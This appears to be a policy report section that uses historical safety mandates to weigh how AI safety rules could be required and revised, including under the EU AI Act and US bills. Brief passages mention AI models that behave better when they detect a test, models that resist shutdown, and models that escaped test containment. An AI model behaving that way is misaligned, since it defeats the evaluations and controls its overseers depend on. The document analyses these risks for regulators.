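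According to the European Parliament's *Industrial Emissions Directive*, the European Commission must review how the directive is working every five years from 2028, taking emerging techniques into account. Member states had until 1 July 2026 to put the changes into national law, so there has been little time to see results. The Commission has already proposed targeted changes to the rules, partly to avoid unnecessary costs. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) describes the aim as simplifying the rules and reducing the administrative burden. The rules could therefore change again before firms have adjusted to the last revision, despite the fixed review cycle.

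### What carries over to AI

Companies improve whatever a rule rewards, and this is the finding most likely to apply to AI. Operators of plants that had to remove 90% of their sulphur looked for cheaper ways to remove 90%. If a law requires a watermark but sets no standard for how well it resists attack, companies will probably make watermarks cheaper before they make them more robust. Rewarding companies for exceeding the minimum would help, as allowances did for scrubbers.

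The scrubber case also weakens the argument for funding research and waiting until a technique matures. Scrubbers were unreliable in 1970, and they improved largely because regulation created demand for them. But even unreliable scrubbers removed some sulphur, and the amount was easy to measure. The case therefore supports requiring AI techniques early if they already work to some extent and inspectors can test them, as with controls on access to model weights. It gives much less support to requiring a method for controlling models that resist shutdown, because buyers and inspectors might not be able to tell whether a new version of the method was better.

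Measurement is the biggest obstacle to applying BAT standards to AI. A sensor in a chimney measures the pollutant itself, while most AI tests measure a proxy for harm. A regulator could find the developer with the best red-teaming results and make that developer's score the limit, but another team might score the same model differently. Without an accepted test, regulators would probably require the leading developer's procedures instead, which is much closer to mandating a technique.

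Exempting existing systems from new rules should discourage replacement less in AI than in power generation. Developers replace their models far more often than power companies replace boilers, so the exemption matters for less time. But people can keep running old copies of open-weight models for as long as they like. Strict rules for new releases could make those copies more attractive, just as the scrubber rule did for old plants.

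Car makers have sometimes cheated on emissions tests. Volkswagen, for example, used software that detected the official test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. AI models that behave better when they recognise a test pose a similar problem, even if nobody designed them to do so. But unlike exhaust gas passing through a filter, attackers adapt to defences, so experience with an AI safety technique can help attackers as well as the technique's users.

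## Safety technologies that were mandated and then reversed

In 1990, Congress stopped requiring scrubbers at new power plants, although scrubbers worked. Other required technologies have turned out worse. Some failed in everyday use, and others worked but either annoyed people so much that they rejected them or caused a different harm. More testing might have caught the faulty devices, but it does little when people refuse to use a device that works.

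### The seat-belt interlock

In August 1973 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began requiring an ignition interlock in new cars. The interlock kept a car from starting until the driver had sat down and pulled out or fastened the seat belt. NHTSA would have preferred airbags or belts that fastened themselves, but these were behind schedule.

The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) found only one study of seat belt interlocks that NHTSA had funded before the rule. In that study, drivers of rental cars wore belts on 23% of trips without any reminder, about 50% with a buzzer and light, and 56% when an interlock was added. The difference between the last two rates wasn't statistically significant, and a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own cars.

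The interlock did better on the road than in that study. A survey of 19 cities found that about 67% of drivers wore belts in 1974 cars, compared with 28% in 1973 cars, which had only the buzzer and light. But belt use fell as owners disconnected the interlock or found ways around it. Drivers complained to Congress, which banned the requirement in October 1974, 14 months after it took effect. Congress could act quickly because it needed no new evidence and millions of voters faced the problem whenever they started their cars.

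The ban also created a lock-in. Under the text in the U.S. Code (2009), a safety standard could not even allow manufacturers to comply by fitting an interlock. Congress removed that restriction in 2012, but the current text, *49 U.S.C. § 30124*, still prevents NHTSA from requiring one.

NHTSA replaced the seat belt interlock with a reminder light and chime lasting four to eight seconds. In a 1976 test at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers with this reminder wore belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder. The reminder requirement was still in force in 2004.

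### Utah's digital signatures

Utah's Digital Signature Act of 1995 gave legal backing to one way of signing electronic documents. The signer uses a secret cryptographic key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. A licensed company, called a certification authority, confirms who owns the key. The Act didn't require anyone to sign this way, so it was closer to a safe harbour than a mandate.

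The cryptography was sound, but no state had passed such a law before, and legislators had little evidence of how people would want to sign documents online. They still endorsed a particular certificate format, X.509. FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and "Digital Signature" Legislation* describes critics' fears that such laws would discourage later inventions and favour the few companies that owned the necessary patents. Biddle, in *Misplaced Priorities*, objected that the Act exposed users to potentially unlimited losses. For example, someone whose secret key was stolen might have to pay for contracts the thief had signed.

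Utah retreated from its digital signature law in stages. The Utah Legislature's *Amendments to Digital Signature Act* (2000) made it optional for a state agency to act as a certification authority, which had been required. That year, a federal law recognised electronic signatures without specifying a technology. In *Utah's PKI experiment*, Udell (2002) recalled that the federal law's lack of guidance had dismayed him at first. He had then accepted that governments shouldn't prescribe such methods, but he kept changing his mind.

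Utah repealed its Digital Signature Act in 2006, after 11 years. Repeal was easy partly because other laws already covered electronic signatures. The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* says notaries could continue to work electronically.

Utah's legislators had chosen a durable format in X.509, which websites now use to prove their identity to browsers. But most people preferred simpler ways to sign, such as typing a name or clicking a button.

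### Antilock brakes for trucks

Antilock brakes briefly release a wheel that is about to lock, so the tyre can grip the road again. In March 1975 NHTSA began requiring new trucks to stop from 60 miles an hour within a set distance without locking their wheels for more than a moment. NHTSA denied that this amounted to requiring antilocks, but in *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978) the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, concluded that manufacturers had no other practical way to comply.

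Antilock brakes had already worked on some cars and aircraft, and NHTSA believed they were reliable enough for trucks. It based this belief mainly on manufacturers' testimony and the absence of reported accidents, and did almost no reliability testing of its own before the rule took effect.

The problems began with mass production. One haulage company found that 65% of the antilocks on its trailers were malfunctioning, and a later check by the same company found 48%. A check by General Motors found 59% out of action. These samples were small. The faults were dangerous because manufacturers had also fitted stronger front brakes to meet the required stopping distance. If the antilock failed, those brakes could make a truck swerve or jackknife, so a new truck could be more dangerous than an old one. Some warning lights flashed constantly, and drivers or fleet managers disconnected them.

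Truck makers and fleets had been complaining about the brake rule since early 1974, and President Ford could have stopped it that December. His options, listed with the Department of Transportation's *Truck and Trailer Brake Standards* (1974), included delaying the rule by 30 days and rescinding it. NHTSA let the rule take effect and then relaxed the stopping distance. The industry was able to end the antilock requirement because the law let affected companies challenge a standard in court. In April 1978, three years after the rule took effect, the Ninth Circuit suspended the parts that made antilocks necessary. The court agreed that trucks needed better brakes, but said NHTSA had to make sure its rules didn't make the roads more dangerous.

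The ruling nearly ended production of truck antilocks in the United States. According to NHTSA's *Stability and Control of Medium and Heavy Vehicles During Braking* (1995), one manufacturer's output fell from about 180,000 units a year to 500 by 1984. NHTSA later tested antilocks on 200 working trucks for two years. Nineteen components failed, within the range of 4 to 20 malfunctions that European experience had suggested. A new rule required antilocks on the tractor units of large trucks from March 1997, this time without the need for such aggressive brakes.

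The second mandate lasted, but its benefits were modest. Allen (2010), in *The Effectiveness of ABS in Heavy Truck Tractors and Trailers*, estimated that antilock brakes reduced reported crashes by 3%, compared with the roughly 9% NHTSA engineers had predicted from German crash reports. Jackknifing fell sharply, but in fatal crashes trucks ran into the vehicle ahead more often, and the overall reduction in fatal crashes was not statistically significant. The fleet trial had shown that the brakes were reliable, but not how many crashes they would prevent.

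### California's furniture rule

A 1972 California law required upholstered furniture to be fire retardant and left a state bureau to decide what that meant. Volz (2025), in *A Proposal to Permanently Ban Flame Retardant Chemicals*, found no explanation in the public record of why legislators proposed the law. The bureau's 1975 standard, Technical Bulletin 117 (TB 117), included a test in which the foam inside furniture had to withstand a small flame for 12 seconds.

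Manufacturers could use any material that passed. Flame-retardant chemicals were the cheapest and most convenient choice, according to a 2012 California State Assembly memo. Because manufacturers preferred to make one version for the whole country, the chemicals also ended up in homes in other states.

The test didn't resemble a real fire, because on a sofa the fabric burns first and exposes the foam to a much larger flame. In 2013, the California Bureau of Electronic and Appliance Repair, Home Furnishings and Thermal Insulation proposed a new standard. Its *Initial Statement of Reasons* cited federal research that found no significant difference between treated and untreated foam. Low concentrations of the flame retardants could even worsen the damage from a smouldering cigarette. This was a serious defect because smoking caused an estimated 44 of the 50 deaths from furniture fires in California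 each year. The chemicals also escaped from the foam into people's homes. Manufacturers phased out one widely used group in 2004 because of concerns about its toxicity, and replaced it with another.

Federal scientists had noticed the problem long before California acted. One study came from the National Bureau of Standards, which changed its name in 1988, so the study was apparently at least 25 years old by 2013. Home Furnishing Business' *Flash Points* reports that Governor Jerry Brown demanded a revision after a Chicago Tribune investigation into the chemicals. California's bureau could change the test by regulation, and it could draw on an industry test based on cigarettes that had existed since the late 1990s and that 80–85% of US manufacturers already followed. Manufacturers could switch to California's version from January 2014 and had to by January 2015, according to Franken (2014).

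The replacement may not work well either. In *The Feasibility Benefits and Costs of Adopting TB117 2013* (2016), staff of the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission found that the new test gave inconsistent results and doubted that it dealt effectively with smouldering fires. Volz favours barriers between the fabric and the foam, which slowed the spread of flames in federal tests. But California will ban fibreglass barriers from 2027 because people might inhale the fragments, and Volz fears that manufacturers will return to using more chemicals.

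### Compulsory password changes

Many organisations have made their staff change passwords every few months, so that a stolen password would stop working at the next change. A US Department of Defense guideline recommended in 1985 that no password should last more than a year. If passwords change every 90 days, one stolen at a random time will work for another 45 days on average, so the rule is a weak defence against a thief who can copy a company's files in an hour.

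The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the National Bureau of Standards, publishes security guidelines for federal agencies that many companies also follow. NIST explains that people choose weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to change them. They also tend to make predictable changes, such as increasing a number by one. Researchers at the University of North Carolina tested this in 2010 with passwords from old university accounts. Given one password, they could guess its replacement within five attempts for about 17% of the accounts.

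NIST advised against routine password changes in 2017, 32 years after the Department of Defense guideline. It still wanted organisations to force a change when they had evidence that someone had stolen a password. In July 2025, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Lefkovitz and colleagues, 2025) turned the advice into a prohibition. NIST didn't need a legislature's approval for either step, but the 2025 revision took almost four years, with two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments, according to NIST (2025). Because NIST's guidelines don't bind most private companies, some websites continued to demand regular changes.

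### Oxygenated petrol and MTBE

In 1990 Congress required petrol in the most polluted US cities to contain at least 2% oxygen by weight, to help it burn more completely. According to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Federal Reformulated Fuels Act of 2000* (2000), senators added the requirement to the committee's bill during floor debate. Supporters expected refiners to use ethanol, but the law let them choose, and most chose the additive MTBE, which was cheaper and easier to obtain. By 1999 MTBE was in 87% of the petrol sold under the programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *MTBE in Gasoline* (2006).

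MTBE had been found in groundwater by the mid-1980s, but officials considered this a minor problem. MTBE dissolves easily, moves quickly through soil and breaks down slowly, and a tiny amount can make water undrinkable. Most of the contamination came from leaking underground tanks, and the law increased the amount of MTBE stored in them. In February 1996 Santa Monica, California, found MTBE in its water and closed seven of its 11 wells, losing more than half of its daily supply.

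The benefits were harder to measure. Ozone in Los Angeles fell by 18% in the first summer after the cleaner petrol arrived there, but that petrol had other improvements besides the added oxygen. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that the oxygen probably did little to reduce ozone. The evidence was better for carbon monoxide, which fell by about 10% in some cities that used oxygenated petrol in winter.

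In 1999 an expert panel set up by the EPA recommended ending the oxygen requirement for petrol. California asked for a waiver that year, but the law allowed one only if the added oxygen interfered with meeting air quality standards. Water contamination was not grounds for a waiver, and the EPA refused the request in 2001. At least 25 states eventually restricted MTBE, but refiners still had to add oxygen, usually by switching to ethanol.

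Some refiners had been discussing since 1997 how to make petrol that met the programme's pollution limits without added oxygen, but the law didn't let them sell it in the cities concerned. This is strong evidence of lock-in, because the law blocked a known method even if it met the same limits.

Congress repealed the requirement in August 2005. The repeal took effect nationally in May 2006, 11 years after the rule came into force. The same law required refiners to use growing amounts of renewable fuel, which gave ethanol producers a new guaranteed market. Negotiators dropped a proposal to protect MTBE producers from lawsuits because they couldn't agree on it in time.

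### Airbags were corrected and kept

From the 1987 model year, NHTSA phased in a requirement for cars to protect people automatically in a crash. Manufacturers first used automatic belts, but these were awkward and sometimes unreliable, so they switched to airbags. In 1991, Congress passed a law specifically requiring airbags.

Early airbags had to protect an average-sized man without a seat belt in a 30-mile-an-hour crash. That was a reasonable aim when few people wore belts, but it required the bags to inflate with great force. Manufacturers had warned since the 1970s that this force could injure a child close to the dashboard. NHTSA later estimated that airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008. Most were passengers, and more than 90% of those passengers were children or infants. Small drivers who sat close to the steering wheel were also at risk.

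Crash investigators and victims' families brought the deaths to public attention. In March 1997, about ten years after the phase-in began, NHTSA kept the airbag requirement but allowed a gentler test so that manufacturers could make bags inflate with 20–35% less force. The agency later found that children in the front seat were 45% less likely to die in a frontal crash with the redesigned bags, and that adults had lost no measurable protection. Repealing the requirement would have done much more harm, since NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives by 2017.

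### Electronic stability control

NHTSA had much better evidence when it required electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to help a driver recover from a skid. Manufacturers had offered it since 1995, and by 2006 about 29% of new US passenger vehicles had it, so NHTSA could compare the crash records of similar vehicles with and without it. Single-vehicle crashes were 34% less common in cars with the system and 59% less common in sport utility vehicles with it. A 2007 rule, still in force, required it on all new passenger vehicles by the 2012 model year.

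People die while regulators wait for field evidence. NHTSA could wait because car crashes are frequent enough to show a difference within a few years, but nobody could test a defence against an AI catastrophe this way.

### How long correction took

| Requirement | Took effect | Ended or changed | Time | Who acted | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | 1973 | 1974 | 14 months | Congress | People rejected it |
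| Truck antilocks | 1975 | 1978 | 3 years | Federal court | Unreliable in use |
| Early airbags (corrected, not repealed) | 1987 models | 1997 | About 10 years | NHTSA | Killed some children and small adults |
| Utah's digital signatures | 1995 | 2006 | 11 years | State legislature | People preferred simpler methods |
| Oxygen in petrol | 1995 | 2006 | 11 years | Congress | MTBE polluted water |
| Regular password changes | 1985 guideline | 2017 | 32 years | NIST | People chose predictable passwords |
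| TB 117 | 1975 | 2014 | 38 years | State bureau | Treated foam did little to stop real fires, and the chemicals escaped |

Mandates were reversed fastest when the people using the technology could see the problem. Drivers knew that their cars wouldn't start, and haulage companies could check their own brakes, but families couldn't tell that the treated foam in their sofas was no safer than untreated foam. Organised opposition also helped, since truck makers could afford a lawsuit and drivers could write to Congress.

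### Why these cases can't show how often mandates fail

Most of these cases are well known because something went wrong, so counting them doesn't reveal how often mandates fail. Ten failures would be a failure rate of 5% if regulators had adopted 200 mandates, but 50% if they had adopted only 20. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to list every mandate that a regulator adopted in a given period, including uneventful ones such as those for car mirrors and lamps, and find out what happened to each.

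Even a full list of reversals would be a poor measure of failure. The short seat-belt reminder did almost nothing but stayed in place for decades, while the requirement for truck antilocks returned once they were reliable. The times in the table may also understate how long correction takes, because they leave out bad requirements that nobody has corrected yet.

### Where AI techniques could fail in the same way

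Requiring human approval of an AI agent's actions has the same weakness as the seat-belt interlock: it works only if the people it interrupts cooperate. Drivers fastened their belts behind the seat to turn off earlier reminders, and users of Claude Code approved nearly all of its requests. If a law required approval for every action, users would probably approve most of them without checking.

Strict controls on model weights could fail as mandatory password changes did if staff find them inconvenient and work around them in ways that make theft easier. A researcher might keep a spare copy of the weights on a less secure machine, just as an employee might add a number to an old password.

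TB 117 shows the risk of testing without the conditions that make a danger worse. Its flame test checked foam without the burning fabric that would surround it on a sofa. Red-teaming would have the same defect if testers examined a model without the tools customers will connect to it. A watermark test that covers compression and cropping but not deliberate removal also omits the hardest condition.

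AI shutdown systems could fail the way truck antilock systems did. Both may sit unused until an emergency, so a fault can go unnoticed unless someone tests them regularly. The danger is greater if a company gives its agents more power because it trusts the shutdown system, just as truck makers fitted stronger brakes that were safe only while the antilock systems worked.

The MTBE case resembles a requirement to test models for dangerous abilities. The oxygen rule increased the use of MTBE, which was stored in leaky tanks, and a testing rule could increase the number of dangerous experiments in poorly contained environments. Models escaped from such environments in 2026 even though no law required the tests. Repairing the tanks would have prevented much of the water pollution, and better containment could make the tests safer without ending them.

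## How AI safety requirements can be revised as methods change

Refiners had to keep adding oxygen to petrol for years after an expert panel advised against it, because only Congress could change the statute. NIST could change its advice on passwords without a vote, but still took decades to do so. To revise a rule in good time, someone needs both the power to change it and a reason to look at the evidence.

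Legislators can choose from several tools. The ratings below are rough because a tool's speed depends on who uses it and how much they disagree.

| Tool | Speed | Legal certainty | Exposure to lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the statute | Months to decades | High once passed | High, but mostly public |
| Agency rule | Often more than a year | High, unless a court overturns it | High, with written comments on record |
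| Technical standard | Often several years | High if the law recognises it | High, and hard for outsiders to see |
| Code of practice | Months | Medium | High, because companies help to shape it |
| "State of the art" wording | Immediate | Low | Moves from the legislature to the officials who interpret it |
| Equivalence clause | As fast as a company can prove its case | Low until the regulator agrees | Limited to individual approvals |
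| Sunset clause | Fixed date | Low as the date approaches | High at every renewal |
| Review triggered by evidence | Depends on how soon problems come to light | Medium | Lower if the investigators are independent |

The EU's AI Act uses the phrase "state of the art" in its requirements for model testing, so the wording doesn't need to be revised as methods change. But a company may learn what the phrase required only when a regulator or court disagrees with the company's interpretation.

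A sunset clause makes a rule lapse unless legislators renew it. One might have ended the oxygen requirement sooner, but a good rule can also lapse if a divided legislature fails to vote in time.

### Why promised reviews often don't happen

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for US programmes that update their rules as knowledge improves. To qualify, a programme had to commit in advance to reconsidering a rule and gather new evidence for that purpose. Five of the 32 initiatives they examined qualified. Six others were policies that promised a review every two, three or five years, but the researchers couldn't confirm that any had been put into practice.

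Some agencies changed rules without collecting new evidence. NHTSA studied how well its past rules had worked, but the staff McCray and colleagues interviewed didn't know of any rule it had adjusted as a result.

The most developed of the five programmes sets US limits on common air pollutants. Congress told the EPA to review each limit every five years. EPA scientists summarise the research, outside specialists check the summary, and other officials decide whether to recommend a new limit. The EPA often missed its deadlines and began several reviews only after someone sued. Even so, the reviews changed what the agency regulated. Its early limits on airborne particles covered visible smoke. When studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness, the EPA switched to particles under 10 micrometres across and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Congress also paid for ten years of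 research timed to inform the reviews. Researchers and their funders have more reason to study a rule when they know it will be reconsidered.

Regulators revise aviation safety rules in response to accidents rather than on a fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation crash and recommends changes, but a different agency writes the rules. Congress made the Board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on some DC-10 aircraft and critics accused the manufacturer and the government of resisting the Board's advice. The authorities have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations across all forms of transport.

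All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rule. AI regulation could do the same. A body such as the UK AI Security Institute could report on whether a required technique still works, and a regulator could then decide how to respond.

Reviews triggered by evidence also depend on someone noticing the harm. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain that drug regulators can order new warnings or withdraw a product after approving it, and that they usually know which side effects to look for. McCray and colleagues point out that even then, busy doctors have to suspect the drug, doubt their own choice of treatment and take the trouble to report the side effect. AI regulators know less about which harms to look for, so they may need to schedule reviews as well as respond to incidents.

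### Europe's late standards

The AI Act combines several of these tools. It provides for harmonised standards and codes of practice, and Article 41 lets the European Commission write "common specifications" if a standard is late or inadequate. These specifications give companies the same presumption of compliance as a harmonised standard, but a company may use another method that it can justify as at least equivalent. The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires the Commission to review the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year, and to report on the whole law every four years from 2029.

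Standards were meant to be the flexible part of the EU's AI Act, but they have arrived late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and then an extended one that August. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the first harmonised standard, EN 18286, on 19 October 2026, 41 months after the request. It covers quality management, so providers still have no harmonised standard on how to design human oversight.

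The Commission hasn't yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It recommends the code of practice instead, but following the code doesn't give a company the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

Outsiders also have trouble seeing who influences the standards. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission in November 2026 to make the development of these standards more open. Moving a technical choice from a legislature to a standards body may therefore make lobbying harder to see without reducing it.

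### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the statute because the standards were late. The European Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025 in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported that negotiators had expected a deal in late April but disagreed about products that EU safety law already covered. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the text on 16 June, and it took effect on 27 July. The high-risk rules would otherwise have started six days later, before any harmonised standard existed.

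The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months and added two banned practices. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, lists 11 changes in all and notes that the EU didn't roll back anything already in force.

Amending the statute took just over eight months, much less time than writing the first standard, even though legislatures are usually assumed to be slower than standards bodies. But changing a date is far easier than agreeing on how to test an AI system. A fixed start date also put pressure on the negotiators that the standards bodies apparently didn't feel, since they had already missed two deadlines.

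Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU only bought itself time. The Omnibus is good evidence that the EU can postpone a requirement quickly, but weak evidence that it can replace one technique with another, because the wording on human oversight stayed the same. Companies may also have learned from the Omnibus to wait, since those that had paid to be ready by August 2026 gained little.

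### New American rules within 90 days

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would set a much faster schedule. The Department of Homeland Security would have to issue its shutdown rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would have to update the definitions of which companies and systems the law covers on the same schedule.

The U.S. House of Representatives draft doesn't exempt the Department from the ordinary procedure for federal rules. An agency normally publishes a proposal, invites public comments, responds to the important ones and then publishes a final rule. If the Department allowed 60 days for comments, it would have 30 days left to write the proposal, read the comments and finish the rule. An agency can skip the comment period for "good cause", but courts read that exception narrowly.

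In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the 16 rules it examined had taken about four years on average. At that pace, the Department would be working on four annual shutdown rules at once. Later rules should go faster than the first because most of the text would carry over, but the Department might still have to start each revision before it had learned much from the previous one.

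A missed deadline would matter most in the first year. Companies would have to maintain a shutdown capability only once the Department's rule required it, so a late rule would delay the whole duty. The Department's emergency powers don't depend on the rule, so it might order a shutdown at a company that had never built a system for carrying one out. In later years, a missed deadline would leave the old rule in force, because the bill has no sunset clause.

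The bill doesn't require each year's rule to differ from the last, so an overworked department could meet its legal deadline by reissuing the same text. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days, which would provide some evidence for revisions, but those reports would mostly describe failures. Requiring a yearly review, with a new rule only when the evidence supports one, would be more realistic than requiring a new rule every year.

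### A federal ceiling or a federal floor

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, takes roughly that approach. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A new official in the Department of Commerce would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, and would then review those requirements at least once a year and update them if necessary. The bill requires the ordinary procedure with public comments, so even 180 days may be too short.

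The bill deals more directly with outdated verification methods. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed private verifier, and applicants for a licence would have to explain how they would keep their tests up to date. The official would have to revoke the licence if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete. The bill also limits emergency orders against a dangerous model. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary of Commerce made a fresh finding of danger.

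The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the official could raise that threshold but not lower it. If better training methods made a model trained with less compute just as dangerous, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it. In the EU, the AI Office can designate a model for coverage even if it falls below the usual threshold. CSIS describes a compromise that California considered for SB 53 but dropped. The state's attorney general would have reported such a gap to the legislature and waited for a new law.

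The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The federal rules in these areas would be a ceiling, not a minimum that states could exceed. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at statutes such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, so the word "new" apparently does not protect existing laws.

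California's recommendations of November 2026 included a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents. The state could adopt that deadline under a federal floor, but probably not under the FRONTIER Act. The bill's list does not include shutdown or watermarking, so California could probably still require a shutdown capability. But it might not be able to make developers hire an outsider to check that the capability worked.

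The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Uniformity could also make revision easier, because companies could drop an obsolete method after one change in federal law. That advantage depends on the federal government acting, and Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. CSIS values the states as test beds for federal law, and a federal standard that barred stricter state rules would end some of those tests.

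An expiry date on the ceiling would reduce the risk. The sponsors' draft of June 2026 would have overridden state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping limits on state law made it harmful overall. The July bill's ceiling has no expiry date, so if Congress later neglected the law, states could not make up for it by updating their own rules in those three areas.

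### Proving that another method is as safe

Aviation has used equivalence clauses for decades. Under section 21.21 of the US aviation regulations, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can certify an aircraft that doesn't meet a design standard if other features provide "an equivalent level of safety". The manufacturer has to supply the evidence. For example, the Boeing 787 can have green exit signs showing a running figure, although the US standard calls for red letters. The FAA could accept them without rewriting the standard for other aircraft.

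American vehicle law is stricter. A car maker that wants to try a new safety feature in place of a required one can ask NHTSA for an exemption, but it has to submit its research and show that the feature is at least as safe. The exemption covers no more than 2,500 vehicles a year and lasts up to two years, although the company can apply to renew it. That is enough for a trial, but to put the feature in a popular model, the company has to persuade NHTSA to change the rule.

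Both systems put the burden of proof on the company, which knows its product best and gains from the change. If the regulator had to prove that a new method was worse, companies could adopt weak methods faster than officials could test them. But the burden is fair only if a suitable test exists. The equivalence clause in the EU's March 2026 draft code on AI-generated content would have been almost useless because there was no such test.

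AI developers can produce evidence of equivalence for some techniques. If a law required human approval of an agent's actions, a company could submit an experiment like Anthropic's with Claude Code, ideally run by someone independent. Equivalence would be much harder to prove for a method meant to stop a model that resists shutdown.

### A watermarking clause that can be updated

Suppose a law contains this provision: "A provider shall embed an invisible watermark in every image its system generates." It mandates a technique but provides no way to replace it. The following version, also invented, is longer but easier to revise.

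1. A provider shall enable platforms and the public to recognise images its system has generated, after ordinary editing and sharing.
2. A provider meets this duty if it embeds an invisible watermark and offers a free public detector.
3. A provider may use another method if it shows that the method serves the purpose in paragraph 1 at least as well as a watermark. The regulator shall decide within 90 days and publish its reasons.
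4. Every year, each provider shall publish an independent laboratory's results showing how often its marks survive ordinary handling and deliberate removal, and how often its detector flags genuine images.
5. By 1 January 2029, and every two years after that, the regulator shall use these results to decide whether to keep paragraph 2. If it misses the date, paragraph 2 lapses and the rest stays in force.

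The first paragraph has to be precise because whether a new method is equivalent depends on the law's purpose. Suppose 90% of watermarks survive ordinary handling and 40% survive deliberate removal, while a new method's marks survive at rates of 85% and 70%. If people try to remove the mark from 5% of images, watermarks survive on 87.5% of all images and the new marks on about 84%. The new method is slightly worse for labelling ordinary images but much better for exposing people who want to deceive. Because this clause is about ordinary editing and sharing, the regulator should reject the new method as a replacement. A legislature that cared more about deception would need a different first paragraph.

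The second paragraph gives small companies a simple way to comply without running their own research programme. The fourth gives the regulator evidence for its review and lets customers compare providers. Laboratories should publish how often removal succeeds, but not instructions for removal.

Under paragraph 5, only the automatic approval of watermarks in paragraph 2 expires. The duty to make images recognisable continues, so a provider can't escape it by persuading the regulator to delay. If the approval lapsed, providers could keep using watermarks, but each would have to show that its own worked. That would be expensive, so they would have a reason to press the regulator to finish its review on time.

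### The costs of making rules easy to change

McCray and colleagues suggest that a business may tolerate a poorly designed rule more easily than one that keeps changing and disrupting its plans. Agencies also have reasons to avoid reviews. Officials told the researchers that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone reconsider old ones. Enforcement also becomes harder if a company can argue that the rule it broke may soon disappear.

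Frequent revision can also discourage investment in the technique a law requires. Suppose a supplier could develop a better watermark detector for $16 million and sell it for $5 million a year over four years, making a profit of $4 million. If a review after two years had an even chance of ending the requirement, and therefore the sales, the supplier's expected revenue would fall from $20 million to $15 million, less than the development cost, so it wouldn't build the detector. A regulator could promise to accept an approved method for four years whatever the review decided, but it would then have to keep accepting the method even if it turned out to be bad.

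Every review gives lobbyists another chance to weaken the rule. If each review independently has a 20% chance of weakening it, the chance that at least one does is 67% with five annual reviews and 36% with two reviews over the same five years. Reviews can also strengthen rules, but companies can usually afford to take part in every round, while consumer and safety groups may not be able to. McCray and colleagues suggest this is one reason public-interest groups haven't campaigned for regular reviews.

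Legislators can limit this without giving up on revision. They can schedule frequent reviews of the technique and rare reviews of the underlying duty, as the redrafted clause does. They can also have an independent body publish its assessment of the evidence before the regulator proposes any change. Lobbyists could still press for a weaker rule, but a regulator that went against the evidence would have to explain why in public.
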